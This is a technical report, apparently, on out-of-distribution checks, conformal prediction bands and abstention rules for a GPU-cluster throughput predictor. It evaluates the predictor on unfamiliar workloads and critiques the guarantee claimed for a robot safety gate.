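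Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, use such boxes to monitor image classifiers. They record the values inside the network for each class of training image, cluster them and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor rejects an image if its values lie outside every box for the predicted class. Henzinger and colleagues stress that values inside a box don't prove that the image belongs to the class.

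Smaller boxes raise more false alarms. Each box has at most $2d$ runs that fix its limits, so if a fixed rule, such as model family, sorts exchangeable runs into $K$ groups, the limit on false alarms becomes

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2dK}{n+1}$$

With seven features and five groups, the formula gives 15% for 460 runs, compared with 3% for a single box. For 65 workload cells it gives more than 100%, so it offers no protection. Henzinger and colleagues had a similar problem with a traffic-sign dataset that had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

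Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around inputs that the network classified wrongly. Their monitor accepts an input that lies only in boxes around correctly classified inputs, and marks an input as uncertain if it lies in both kinds of box. A scheduler could do the same, drawing the second kind of box around benchmark runs whose held-out errors exceeded the tolerance.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This measures how far an input is from the average, allowing for correlations. For two features that are $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard deviations from their means, the distance is

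$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose context length and concurrency have a correlation of −0.9. A request two standard deviations above average on context length and two below on concurrency has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A request two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 8.9, though a box could accept both requests. But if the data form two separate clusters, a request in the gap between them is close to the overall average, so its distance is small even though it is unlike the data in either cluster.

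A typical nearest-neighbour check averages the distances from a new input to the five closest runs in the training data. On a cluster, all five may come from one workload cell, so a single unusual cell could make a whole region look familiar. Counting cells instead of runs avoids this. A single distance limit may also be too strict where runs are sparse or too loose where they are dense. *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) therefore gives each training case its own threshold.

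In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate how densely the training data cover any point by placing a small hump over each training case and adding the humps together. Each hump has a limited width, so the density is exactly zero far from all the data. They choose the lowest acceptable density based on prediction errors on held-out cases.

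They tested this on five datasets, mostly about materials, with four types of model. They called a prediction acceptable if its error was smaller than the average distance of outcomes from their mean. For one model of diffusion, 57% of all predictions were acceptable, compared with 96% of those that passed the density check. But in seven of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, almost all predictions passed the chosen cut-off. Density predicted the average error of a group of similar cases much better than the error of a single case, but the researchers had formed these groups by density, which may have made the result look better.

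### The checks on one dataset

*Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) tests all these checks except cluster boxes on a model that predicts how strongly chemicals accumulate in living things. The model used five features and was trained on 378 molecules. One test set was drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, and the other came from a different source. "Extra error" is the typical (root-mean-square) error on rejected molecules minus that on accepted ones. For comparison, the typical error on the whole random test set was 0.60.

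| Check | Rejected from random set (of 95) | Extra error | Rejected from other source (of 108) | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | – | 2 | 1.80 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Mahalanobis | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 8 | 0.86 | 13 | 1.34 |
| Density | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

The box raised no false alarms on the random set, where the formula allows 10/379, or 2.6%. The hull rejected 23% of those molecules, although the model predicted the ones it rejected slightly better than the rest. The nearest-neighbour check looks best here, but with a second model that used different features, it rejected only one molecule from the random set and seven from the other source, and the extra errors fell to −0.33 and 0.13.

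The density check's many false alarms may come from how Sahigara and colleagues set its cut-off. Each training molecule adds to the density at its own position, while a new molecule doesn't, so new molecules tend to look less familiar than they are. A scheduler's developer can avoid this by computing distances or densities for held-out runs and setting the cut-off with a conformal p-value. This method works for any of these scores.

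### LEX: a table of errors for each cluster

A model may predict well where training data are sparse and badly where they are plentiful. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes a shift in the data from the limits of a particular model's competence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) similarly separates regions with too little data from regions that the model failed to learn. Distance and density checks can't detect a region that has plenty of data but that the model failed to learn.

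Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026) introduce LEX in *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*. LEX tries to cover both problems by recording the model's past errors in each region. They tested it on one Intel processor with 24 cores, a mix of performance and efficiency cores. A neural network reads hardware counters, which record events such as cache misses, and predicts how many instructions per second a program will complete in the next 100 milliseconds. The processor's resource manager can use the prediction to choose settings such as clock speed.

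Sanad and colleagues first checked whether any single counter could identify bad predictions. They took the 1% of test cases with the largest errors, those above 2.2%, and plotted the distribution of each of eight inputs. The distributions differed from those of the training data but overlapped so much that no threshold on one counter could reliably separate bad predictions from good ones. Since a feature box consists of thresholds on single features, it would probably miss many of these cases. But the evidence comes from plots for one fitted model, and the paper doesn't report how many of the cases a box would catch.

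LEX works in four steps:

1. **Embedding.** The first two layers of the prediction network turn the recent counter readings into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding. Gradient-boosted trees have no such layers, so for them the paper proposes training a small neural network to imitate the model.
2. **Gaussian mixture.** LEX describes the training embeddings as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and weight.
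3. **Error table.** For each cluster, LEX stores the 90th-percentile error, which 90% of the cases in that cluster don't exceed.
4. **Lookup and fallback.** LEX finds the most probable cluster for a new input and looks up its error. If the error is above a chosen limit, the resource manager uses a conservative fallback. Otherwise it uses the prediction, with a margin of that percentage on each side.

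In the evaluation, Sanad and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 clusters. They selected 128 every time based on their criterion, so a larger number might have fitted better.

They ran four experiments, always testing on programs absent from the training data. The containment rate is their name for interval coverage.

| Test programs | Cores | Containment rate | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
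| Same benchmark suites | Performance only | 96% | 2.87% |
| Same benchmark suites | Both types | 92% | Not given |
| New benchmark suite | Performance only | 95% | 3.65% |
| New benchmark suite | Both types | 93% | 2.49% |

These averages hide some poor results. In the second experiment, containment was below 50% for some programs, including one called canneal.

The paper's abstract describes LEX's margins as about 17% tighter than those of global baselines, which use one margin for every input. The 17% appears to be a difference in percentage points. In the first experiment, LEX's average margin was 2.87%, compared with 20.28% for a margin equal to the largest training error. LEX's margin was therefore 17.41 percentage points smaller, or 86% smaller in relative terms.

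The largest training error is an easy baseline to beat, because a single bad case can set it. A better comparison would be a constant margin based on held-out programs. When Sanad and colleagues left out each program in turn, using both core types, the 90th-percentile error was 2.3%, so a constant margin of 2.3% would have contained about 90% of those outcomes. LEX contained 92% of outcomes in the matching experiment, but the paper doesn't give its average margin there, so it's unclear whether the clusters improved on a constant.

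### Distant inputs and the source of the errors

LEX can assign a small error to an input far from all its training data. It chooses the cluster $k$ with the highest probability given the embedding $e$:

$$P(k \mid e) = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(e)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(e)}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$ and $p_k(e)$ is its density at $e$. The probabilities always add up to one, so they show which cluster fits best but not whether any cluster fits well.

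Suppose two equally weighted clusters have centres at 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 1. An input at 40 is 30 standard deviations from the nearer centre, yet its probability of belonging to that cluster is almost exactly 1. LEX would give it the same error estimate as an input at 10. LEX assigns an infinite error to a cluster with no training inputs, but this should rarely happen because fitting places the clusters where the inputs are.

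The sum in the denominator is the density of the whole mixture, which is tiny for the input at 40. LEX could therefore abstain when this sum is below a cut-off set on held-out runs, with almost no extra computation. This check would miss an unfamiliar input whose embedding is close to familiar ones, which can happen if the encoder discards whatever made the input unusual.

The paper's text describes the errors in the table as training errors, but a figure caption describes a table built from validation data. If they are training errors, they may be too small for new programs. The comparison favours LEX if they are validation errors, because the baselines use training errors. In the first experiment, a constant margin set at the 90th percentile of training errors contained only 47% of outcomes on new programs, while LEX's table of 90th percentiles contained 96%. A difference in data sources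 might explain part of that gap.

Validation data may not be enough either. Consecutive inputs share four of their five time steps, so a randomly chosen validation set would contain near-copies of training inputs. Holding out whole programs would avoid this, as holding out whole workload cells does for OmniPilot.

### Choosing a trigger for the fallback

Sanad and colleagues describe a fallback but report neither how often LEX would use it nor whether performance would improve. In their 2020 study of video streaming, Rotman and colleagues did measure performance after the switch. They compared three signals for handing control from Pensieve, the learned controller, to the simple rule:

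- **Novelty detection** checks whether recent network speeds resemble the training data.
- **Value uncertainty** measures how much five networks disagree about the future reward, a score for video quality and smooth playback.
- **Action uncertainty** measures how much five separately trained controllers disagree about which video quality to choose.

They set the thresholds so that all three methods performed equally well on familiar network conditions. Each method did better there than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone, because it sometimes switched to the rule unnecessarily. They then tested 30 combinations in which the training and test data came from different sources.

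Action uncertainty did worst, with a lower average than choosing the video quality at random. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, while value uncertainty had the best single result. Training the novelty detector took less than eight seconds, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight for each controller.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that the controllers had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even on familiar conditions. The threshold then had to allow a lot of disagreement, and the method failed to react when conditions changed. A scheduler that compared several advisors' recommendations could have the same problem. On OmniPilot's cluster, for example, advisors might often disagree over harmless near-ties between H100 and H200 GPUs.

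## A test of both checks on a GPU cluster

Balamurugan and Bush tested OmniPilot's bands and feature box on five workload cells they had picked because they lay outside the box. None of the five bands contained the true throughput, and the box flagged all five requests.

### Five cells beyond the benchmark data

One cell used OLMo-2-13B, a model from a family that was missing from the fitting data. The other four used Qwen2.5-7B, which has more benchmark runs than any other model, but with one setting beyond its fitted range. Two had context lengths of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and two had concurrencies of 1,500 and 2,000. OmniPilot predicted each cell's throughput before the run, so nobody could adjust the model to suit the result. For the new family and the longer contexts, the results in tokens per second were:

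| Cell | Prediction | 80% band | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 17,026 | 14,560 to 20,327 | 11,633 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16,000-token context | 16,583 | 8,669 to 17,815 | 24,167 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000-token context | 16,538 | 6,545 to 17,873 | 24,353 | 32% |

At concurrencies of 1,500 and 2,000, OmniPilot predicted 23,174 and 23,663 tokens per second. The runs reached 30,516 and 30,944, so both predictions were 24% too low, and both outcomes also fell outside their bands. On familiar workloads, the average error was about 6%.

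If each band had an 80% chance of containing the outcome and misses were independent, all five would miss in only about 1 in 3,000 tests. The four Qwen cells probably share some causes of error, so they are weaker evidence than four independent cases. But even if the test amounts to only three independent cases (a new family, longer contexts and higher concurrencies), the chance of missing all three would be 0.8%. The bands' interval coverage outside the box is therefore almost certainly below 80%.

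This doesn't contradict the conformal guarantee. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover anything outside the range of the calibration data.

Wider bands could have contained these outcomes, but they would have been much less precise. The throughput at 32,000 tokens was 1.36 times the upper end of its band. OmniPilot applies the same offset to every throughput band on a log scale, so an offset large enough to include this outcome would multiply every upper end by 1.36 and divide every lower end by the same factor. The OLMo band would then run from about 10,700 to 27,700, and its width would rise from 34% of the prediction to 100%. Bands for familiar requests would widen by the same factor at each end, although they are already wide enough.

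All four Qwen predictions were too low, which might lead an operator to reserve more GPUs than necessary. The OLMo prediction was too high, which is worse for anyone with a service target. If the target were 14,000 tokens per second, the whole OLMo band would lie above it, so the overlap rule would have let the advisor answer, and the run would have missed the target by 17%.

Flat extrapolation explains only part of the Qwen errors. Doubling the context length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens changed the prediction by 0.3%, as expected from trees beyond their last threshold. But the measured throughput also changed by less than 1%, so the predicted change was about right even though the predicted throughput was wrong at both lengths.

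### A narrow band around a bad prediction

The OLMo cell is the clearest failure of the width rule. Its band was 5,767 tokens per second wide, or 34% of the prediction:

$$\frac{20{,}327 - 14{,}560}{17{,}026} \approx 0.34$$

The bands around OmniPilot's high-confidence predictions on familiar workloads had an average width of 44%. If an operator had set the width limit at that average, the advisor would have answered the OLMo request, which had the largest percentage error of the five. A limit based on a 20% error tolerance would also have let the request through, because its band ran from 14% below the prediction to 19% above it. A limit below 34% would have stopped the request, but the advisor would then also abstain on many familiar requests that it predicts well.

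The OLMo error is the largest partly because Balamurugan and Bush divide errors by the measured throughput, which makes an overestimate look worse than an underestimate by the same factor. As ratios, the errors in the table are almost the same. The OLMo prediction was 1.46 times the measured value, and the measured values for the two longer contexts were 1.46 and 1.47 times their predictions. Despite these similar errors, the width rule with a limit of 44% would have accepted the OLMo request and rejected the other two, whose bands were 55% and 68% of the prediction.

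Those two rejections would have been partly lucky, because the bands were wide on the wrong side. The bands for the longer contexts extended 48% and 60% below the predicted throughput but only 7% and 8% above it, and the true throughputs were higher than predicted.

The OLMo band is narrow probably because its ends come from leaves fitted to other models. If those models had similar throughputs, the band will be narrow. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* notes that trees of this kind often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

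The same paper proposes a tree whose uncertainty can grow outside its data. Each leaf has a Gaussian process, a model that estimates both a value and its uncertainty from nearby cases. The tree measures the Mahalanobis distance $d$ from the input to the centre of the leaf's training data, then calculates a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\tau)/T}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the distance at which the weight reaches one half, and $T$ sets how gradual the change is. Near the training data, $w$ is close to 0 and the leaf returns its usual constant with a small variance. Far from the data, $w$ is close to 1 and the Gaussian process supplies the prediction and its variance. The band therefore includes a check on the input. This might have widened the OLMo band, but only if the features distinguished OLMo from the training data. Parameter count alone would not, because 13 billion lies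 between sizes that OmniPilot's benchmarks had covered.

For the same reason, the flag on OLMo probably came from its family name or from a size limit narrower than the full range, such as 3 to 9 billion. Balamurugan and Bush don't say which of the seven checks it failed.

### Leaving out whole families

A second experiment tested unfamiliar models on a larger scale. Balamurugan and Bush removed each model family from the data in turn, fitted OmniPilot on the rest and predicted the throughput of the missing family:

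| Family left out | Runs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled | 67 | 11% |
| Llama 3 | 89 | 14% |
| Mistral | 35 | 16% |
| Qwen2 | 236 | 19% |
| Other (Pythia and OLMo) | 7 | 29% |
| Gemma | 19 | 56% |
| Phi | 23 | 126% |

Balamurugan and Bush describe the first four families as related to others in the data and the last three as novel. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Leaving out Qwen2 removes half of the runs and leaving out Phi removes 5%, yet the error for Qwen2 was only 19%. Similarity between families is a plausible explanation, but they don't give a measure of similarity that an operator could apply to a new family before running it.

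The average error was 126%, so at least one Phi prediction must have been more than twice the measured throughput. A prediction that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, because throughput can't be negative.

Results for individual models are less tidy. In these tests, Balamurugan and Bush left out a single model and kept the rest of its family:

| Model left out | Parameters | Average error | Runs |
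|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5% | 6 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 66% | 7 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 67% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2% | 11 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 63% | 6 |
| Qwen2 | 7 billion | 2% | 4 |

The two smaller Gemma models are a problem for the feature box. When the 9-billion model was left out, the fitting data still included Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters. A box would probably have accepted the 9-billion model's predictions, since its family was known and its size was in range, but they were off by 66% on average. The 2-billion model lies just below the stated range of 3 to 9 billion, so a box with those limits would flag its predictions, although their average error was only 5%. Each average comes from only six or seven runs, but the 66% error is the paper's most direct evidence that OmniPilot can fail badly on a request whose individual features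 were all covered by the fitting data.

Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez (2026), in *WattGPU*, had more success with unseen models. They also used gradient-boosted trees, but to predict the delay between output tokens for 42 language models on eight types of GPU. In their offline scenario, all requests arrive at once. In the server scenario, they arrive over time. The median errors were:

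| Missing from the fitting data | Offline | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Only the combination of model and GPU | 12.8% | 4.9% |
| The language model | 15.6% | 5.6% |
| The GPU type | 24.9% | 8.5% |

An unseen language model raised the median error only slightly. This may be because WattGPU describes each model by architectural details such as its number of layers and the size of its internal representations, so a new model can resemble known ones in ways the trees can use. The comparison with OmniPilot is limited because the median doesn't show the worst cases and because related models stayed in the data, which makes these results comparable to OmniPilot's tests on single models, not whole families.

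A family name is also a crude feature for a box. In the WattGPU data, Falcon3, Yi-1.5 and SOLAR all have the architecture type "llama", although they come from different developers. A check on developers' names would reject the first request for any of them, while a check on architecture would recognise it.

A box also treats every out-of-range feature alike, whereas in WattGPU an unseen GPU increased the error much more than an unseen language model did. The choice of GPU remained reliable for unseen language models. Fadel Argerich and colleagues compared the predicted and measured rankings of the GPUs by delay, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For unseen language models, the average score was 0.97 in both scenarios. An advisor that abstained on every new language model would have discarded many good rankings.

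### What the five flags show

Balamurugan and Bush chose the five cells to be outside the box, so a working range check had to flag them even if every prediction was perfect. The result confirms that the check runs, but not that it separates good predictions from bad ones.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues make the same criticism of safety monitors for neural networks in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, because detecting unfamiliar inputs very well can give a false impression of safety. In their experiments, comparing monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs didn't identify the one best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, under which a good monitor also accepts correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

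By that standard, the five-cell test covers only bad predictions outside the box. It includes no accurate predictions there, so it can't measure how often the check abstains needlessly. It also includes no cells inside the box, so it can't show how many bad predictions the check misses. The leave-one-out experiments could help with both questions, since their errors range from 2% to 126%. Balamurugan and Bush say that the check flags novel architectures, but they don't report how often it flagged each family or model.

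Five cases would be too few to estimate a detection rate even if they had been chosen at random. A check that caught only 55% of bad predictions would catch all five about 5% of the time. Balamurugan and Bush acknowledge that the cells illustrate a failure and don't provide an error rate, although their conclusion calls the flagging reliable. They later added data from the test to the fitting set, so the same cells can't be used as an independent test of the updated model.

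The test also does not show what abstention would achieve in practice. OmniPilot still produced a prediction and a band for every cell, so the test examined only the warning label, not the fallback.

Balamurugan and Bush also don't report regret for the five cells, and they give only one measured throughput per cell, which isn't enough to calculate it. OmniPilot's recommendation for OLMo may have been correct despite the 46% error, in which case switching to a fallback could have made the result worse.

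### Combining the two checks

The OLMo result shows that an unfamiliar request can have a narrow band. A familiar workload can also have a wide one, because it may vary a lot from run to run. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two mismatches in image classifiers. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or dog, and it may be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image.

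They also give an example that neither kind of check handles well. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Dogs produced much the same internal values as cats, so a check based on distance between those values had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

In the table below, "narrow" and "wide" are relative to the operator's chosen width limit. The OmniPilot examples assume a limit of 44% of the prediction.

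| Feature box | Band | What it suggests | Which check catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Narrow | Probably a familiar request with consistent past results, but possibly an unusual combination or a change the features don't record | Neither, so any large error is a silent failure |
| Inside | Wide | Similar past runs gave different results, or the model learned this region poorly | Width rule |
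| Outside | Narrow | The model is extrapolating and its band may be overconfident, as with OLMo-2-13B | Feature box |
| Outside | Wide | The request is unfamiliar and the prediction is vague, as with Qwen2.5-7B at the longer contexts | Both |

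## How many abstentions to accept for fewer silent failures

An advisor that uses both checks catches more errors than one that uses either check alone, but it also abstains more often. Every abstention sends a request to the fallback, which makes its own mistakes and has other drawbacks. The operator has to decide how many abstentions to accept for each silent failure prevented.

### The cost rule

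For a request $x$, let $A(x)$ be the expected loss from following the advisor's recommendation. Let $F(x)$ be the expected loss from the fallback, including the cost of running it. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the advisor answers and 0 when it abstains, the average loss over all requests is

$$E[g(X)A(X) + (1-g(X))F(X)] = E[F(X)] + E[g(X)(A(X)-F(X))]$$

The gate affects only the last term, which is smallest when the advisor answers every request where $A(x) < F(x)$ and abstains on every request where $A(x) > F(x)$.

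Suppose a bad recommendation wastes 10 GPU-hours, while a trial measurement takes one GPU-hour and always finds a good configuration. The advisor should abstain when the chance of a bad recommendation is above 10%. If the trial instead leads to a bad choice 5% of the time, the limit rises to 15%.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal trace abstention to this rule, which they credit to Chow, in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026). When their model abstains, a human reviews the case, and the cost is the price of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

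An operator rarely knows the chance of a bad recommendation for each request, but can compare whole gates using average costs. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal derive a break-even price for a review. In a scheduler's terms, it is

$$\text{break-even cost} = \frac{\text{error cost when always answering} - \text{error cost with the gate}}{\text{abstention rate}}$$

where both error costs are averages per request. If an abstention costs less than this, the gate is better than no gate.

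A gate can pass this test and still be too strict. The invented counts at the start of this report had 90 inaccurate predictions in 1,000 requests. A mild gate abstained on 100 requests and left 60 silent failures, while a strict gate abstained on 460 and left 40. Suppose that each silent failure costs one unit, each abstention costs 0.08 and the fallback never fails:

| Gate | Abstentions | Silent failures | Break-even cost | Total cost |
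|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | – | 90 |
| Mild | 100 | 60 | 0.30 | 68 |
| Strict | 460 | 40 | 0.11 | 77 |

The strict gate is better than no gate but worse than the mild one. It abstains 360 more times than the mild gate and prevents only 20 more silent failures, so the extra abstentions are worthwhile only if each is less than 0.056 times as harmful as a silent failure. An operator who tightens a gate should therefore compare each setting with the previous one.

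### Error against acceptance rate

An operator can compare all the possible gates by ranking past requests by a measure of doubt, such as band width, and plotting the average error of the answered requests at each acceptance rate. Rubi and Katz credit the trade-off between errors and rejections to Chow in 1970 and this curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. The error falls as the advisor answers fewer requests if the measure of doubt is useful, and stays flat if it is useless. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as choosing the limit that allows the most answers while meeting a risk target.

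Balamurugan and Bush don't plot this curve for OmniPilot, but they report errors by confidence label for 261 predictions on held-out workload cells:

| Label | Predictions | Average error | Interval coverage | Average band width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 201 | 18% | 69% | 44% |
| Medium | 52 | 146% | 69% | 143% |
| Low | 8 | 39% | 62% | 125% |

Weighting each group's average error by its size gives three points on the curve. These points are calculated from the table, and Balamurugan and Bush do not report them.

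| Policy | Acceptance rate | Average error of answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 44.1% |
| Abstain on "low" | 97% | 44.3% |
| Abstain on "low" and "medium" | 77% | 18% |

OmniPilot's policy of abstaining on "low" slightly raises the average error because the eight rejected predictions were better than average. With only eight cases, this could easily be chance. Also abstaining on "medium" cuts the average error by more than half, but means abstaining on 23% of requests.

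The "low" label comes from the feature box. Balamurugan and Bush don't say what separates "medium" from "high", but it is probably band width, since the medium bands are about three times as wide as the high ones. If so, width was the more useful check on these familiar kinds of workload, while the box was more useful for OLMo-2-13B.

Most of the improvement may come from avoiding a few extreme predictions. The medium group would have an average error of 146% if 47 of its predictions were off by 20% and the other five by about 1,330%. Abstaining on all 52 would then discard 47 predictions that were off by only 20% to avoid five bad ones. In a separate test on held-out cells, the median error was 10% when OmniPilot had 360 runs to learn from, which also suggests that a minority of predictions accounts for much of the 44% average error.

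The averages also don't give the silent-failure rate. With an average error of 18%, the share of high-confidence predictions off by more than 20% could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 90%. An operator would need the individual errors to choose a gate.

All these averages are well above the 6.2% error that Balamurugan and Bush report as their main result. Even the high-confidence predictions had about three times that error. The 6.2% figure comes from pooled cross-validation on 460 runs, and Balamurugan and Bush note that predicting an unseen cell is harder. An operator setting a tolerance for new workloads should start from the held-out-cell figures.

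Abstaining on "medium" doesn't improve interval coverage, which was 69% in both the high and medium groups, below the 80% target. This is consistent with Rubi and Katz's finding that interval width is better at detecting large errors than at detecting interval misses.

### When unfamiliar requests are rare

The value of a feature box depends on how often users send unfamiliar requests. Suppose a check flags 90% of unfamiliar requests and 3% of familiar ones. The table gives the results for 10,000 requests, with invented numbers:

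| Share unfamiliar | Abstentions | Abstentions on unfamiliar requests | Unfamiliar requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 317 | 18 (6%) | 2 |
| 2% | 474 | 180 (38%) | 20 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 1,800 (88%) | 200 |

In the middle row, the check flags 180 of the 200 unfamiliar requests and 294 of the 9,800 familiar ones. Most abstentions are therefore false alarms, even though the check makes few mistakes on either kind of request. Users who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the flag.

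Suppose also that the advisor gets every unfamiliar request wrong and 5% of the familiar ones. Without the check, there would be 690 silent failures when 2% of requests are unfamiliar. The check prevents 195 of them by abstaining 474 times, so it is worthwhile if an abstention is less than 41% as harmful as a silent failure. When only 0.2% of requests are unfamiliar, this threshold falls to about 10%.

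Of the 495 silent failures that remain in the 2% case, 475 are on familiar requests. Catching more unfamiliar requests could remove at most the other 20, so the operator would gain more from a better model or a width check.

### Keeping the band valid on answered requests

Abstention can lower interval coverage on the requests the scheduler answers. Those requests have all passed the gate, but some of the calibration runs would have failed it, so the rank argument no longer applies to the answered requests. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* warns that coverage for selected cases can be far below the target.

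If a band misses with probability at most $\alpha$ over all requests, then

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{answered}) \le \frac{\alpha}{\text{acceptance rate}}$$

An 80% band with a 77% acceptance rate could therefore miss on up to 26% of answered requests.

The simplest repair is to put the calibration runs through the same gate:

1. Fix the gate before looking at the calibration outcomes.
2. Apply it to every calibration run and drop the runs it rejects.
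3. Compute the conformal offset from the remaining runs.

An answered request and the remaining calibration runs have then all passed the same gate. If they were exchangeable before, they still are, and the usual guarantee holds for answered requests, though the calibration set is smaller. A width limit must use the raw bands, because the width of the final bands depends on the offset the operator is trying to compute.

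This repair doesn't work directly if a request's acceptance depends on the other requests, as it does when the gate rejects the widest fifth of today's bands. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the guarantee needed here as coverage given that the system selected this case. A stronger version also conditions on how many cases the system selected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that calibration should use only the runs that remain exchangeable with the new request after selection. To find them, an operator can swap each calibration run with the new request and check whether the gate would still make the same selection.

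*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines two limits for classifiers, one on which cases to answer and another on how many possible labels to report for them. It aims to report as few labels as possible while meeting targets for both the acceptance rate and the risk.

### Limiting silent failures per request

Valid bands don't limit silent failures unless the operator ties the width limit to the error tolerance. Conformal risk control is a more direct method. It replaces the count of band misses with any bounded loss that changes in only one direction as the gate tightens.

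For a scheduler, the loss on a request can be 1 for a silent failure and 0 otherwise. A stricter gate can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse. The operator lists some possible limits on the measure of doubt and picks the loosest one that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{silent failures among the } n \text{ calibration runs} + 1}{n+1} \le r$$

where $r$ is the highest acceptable rate of silent failures. With 99 calibration runs and a 5% target, the gate may let through at most four silent failures. If no limit qualifies, the advisor always abstains.

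The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new request is also a silent failure. Suppose we chose the loosest limit that keeps the failure rate at or below $r$ across all $n+1$ cases, including the new one. That choice would treat every case alike, so under exchangeability the new case's chance of being a silent failure would be at most $r$. The formula's limit is at least as strict, and tightening the gate can't create a silent failure, so the same bound holds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) presents this argument in a more general form.

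The guarantee limits silent failures as a share of all requests. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes the same point about the method, which limits an expected loss over all cases, answered or not. If silent failures are 2% of requests and the advisor answers 40% of requests, 5% of its answers are silent failures.

The argument above fails for one loss that an operator might use to control the rate per answer. Under this loss, an answered request scores $1-r$ if it is a silent failure and $-r$ if it is accurate, while an abstention scores 0. An average score of zero or less means that at most a share $r$ of answers are silent failures. The argument fails because abstaining lowers the score of an inaccurate request but raises that of an accurate one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, proves that the true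 risk can then be almost as high as the loss allows.

The paper's remedy is to replace each loss with its highest value at the current limit or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes the procedure. It is useless here because it raises the loss for every accurate answer from $-r$ to 0. With no negative losses to offset the failures or the allowance for the new case, the average can't meet the target and the advisor always abstains. *Conformal Risk Control* states that the remedy works well only when the loss changes almost entirely in one direction as the limit tightens.

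*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* suggests applying conformal risk control to a loss that penalises both errors and abstentions. This runs into the same difficulty, because a stricter gate reduces the penalty for errors but increases the penalty for abstentions.

### BOKBO's guarantee

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) claims a guarantee per answer using conformal risk control. BOKBO is a gate for robots whose neural network turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The system generates several candidate movements, picks the best and decides whether it is safe enough to carry out. The measure of doubt comes from a separate model that predicts safety violations, mostly excessive force. All the experiments are simulations.

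The paper's main theorem states that at most a chosen share of executed movements will be violations, but its threshold doesn't support that claim. The formula divides the number of executed violations in the calibration data by the number of all calibration decisions, including abstentions, so it limits violations per decision. The proof applies the standard argument for conformal risk control but gives the result as a rate per executed movement without accounting for the acceptance rate.

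The formula limits executed violations as a share of all decisions, so the share of executed movements that are unsafe can exceed the limit. Suppose 10% of movements are unsafe, the limit is 5%, and the measure of doubt is useless, so the gate in effect abstains at random. With plenty of calibration data, the robot acts about half the time under the formula. Executed violations are then 5% of all decisions, which meets the limit, but 10% of executed movements are still unsafe.

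The paper's own results also suggest that the theorem is wrong. One measure of doubt, disagreement among the candidate movements, had almost no correlation with violations (−0.007). The candidates came from adding random noise to a single movement, so their disagreement mainly reflected the amount of noise. If the theorem were right, it would apply to this measure too, but the violation rate per executed movement was within the 5% limit in only 12% of test splits, compared with 86% for the trained predictor.

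The formula also appears to contain a misprint. As written, it selects the strictest limit that meets the condition instead of the loosest, so the robot would never act. The reported acceptance rates show that the software doesn't do this.

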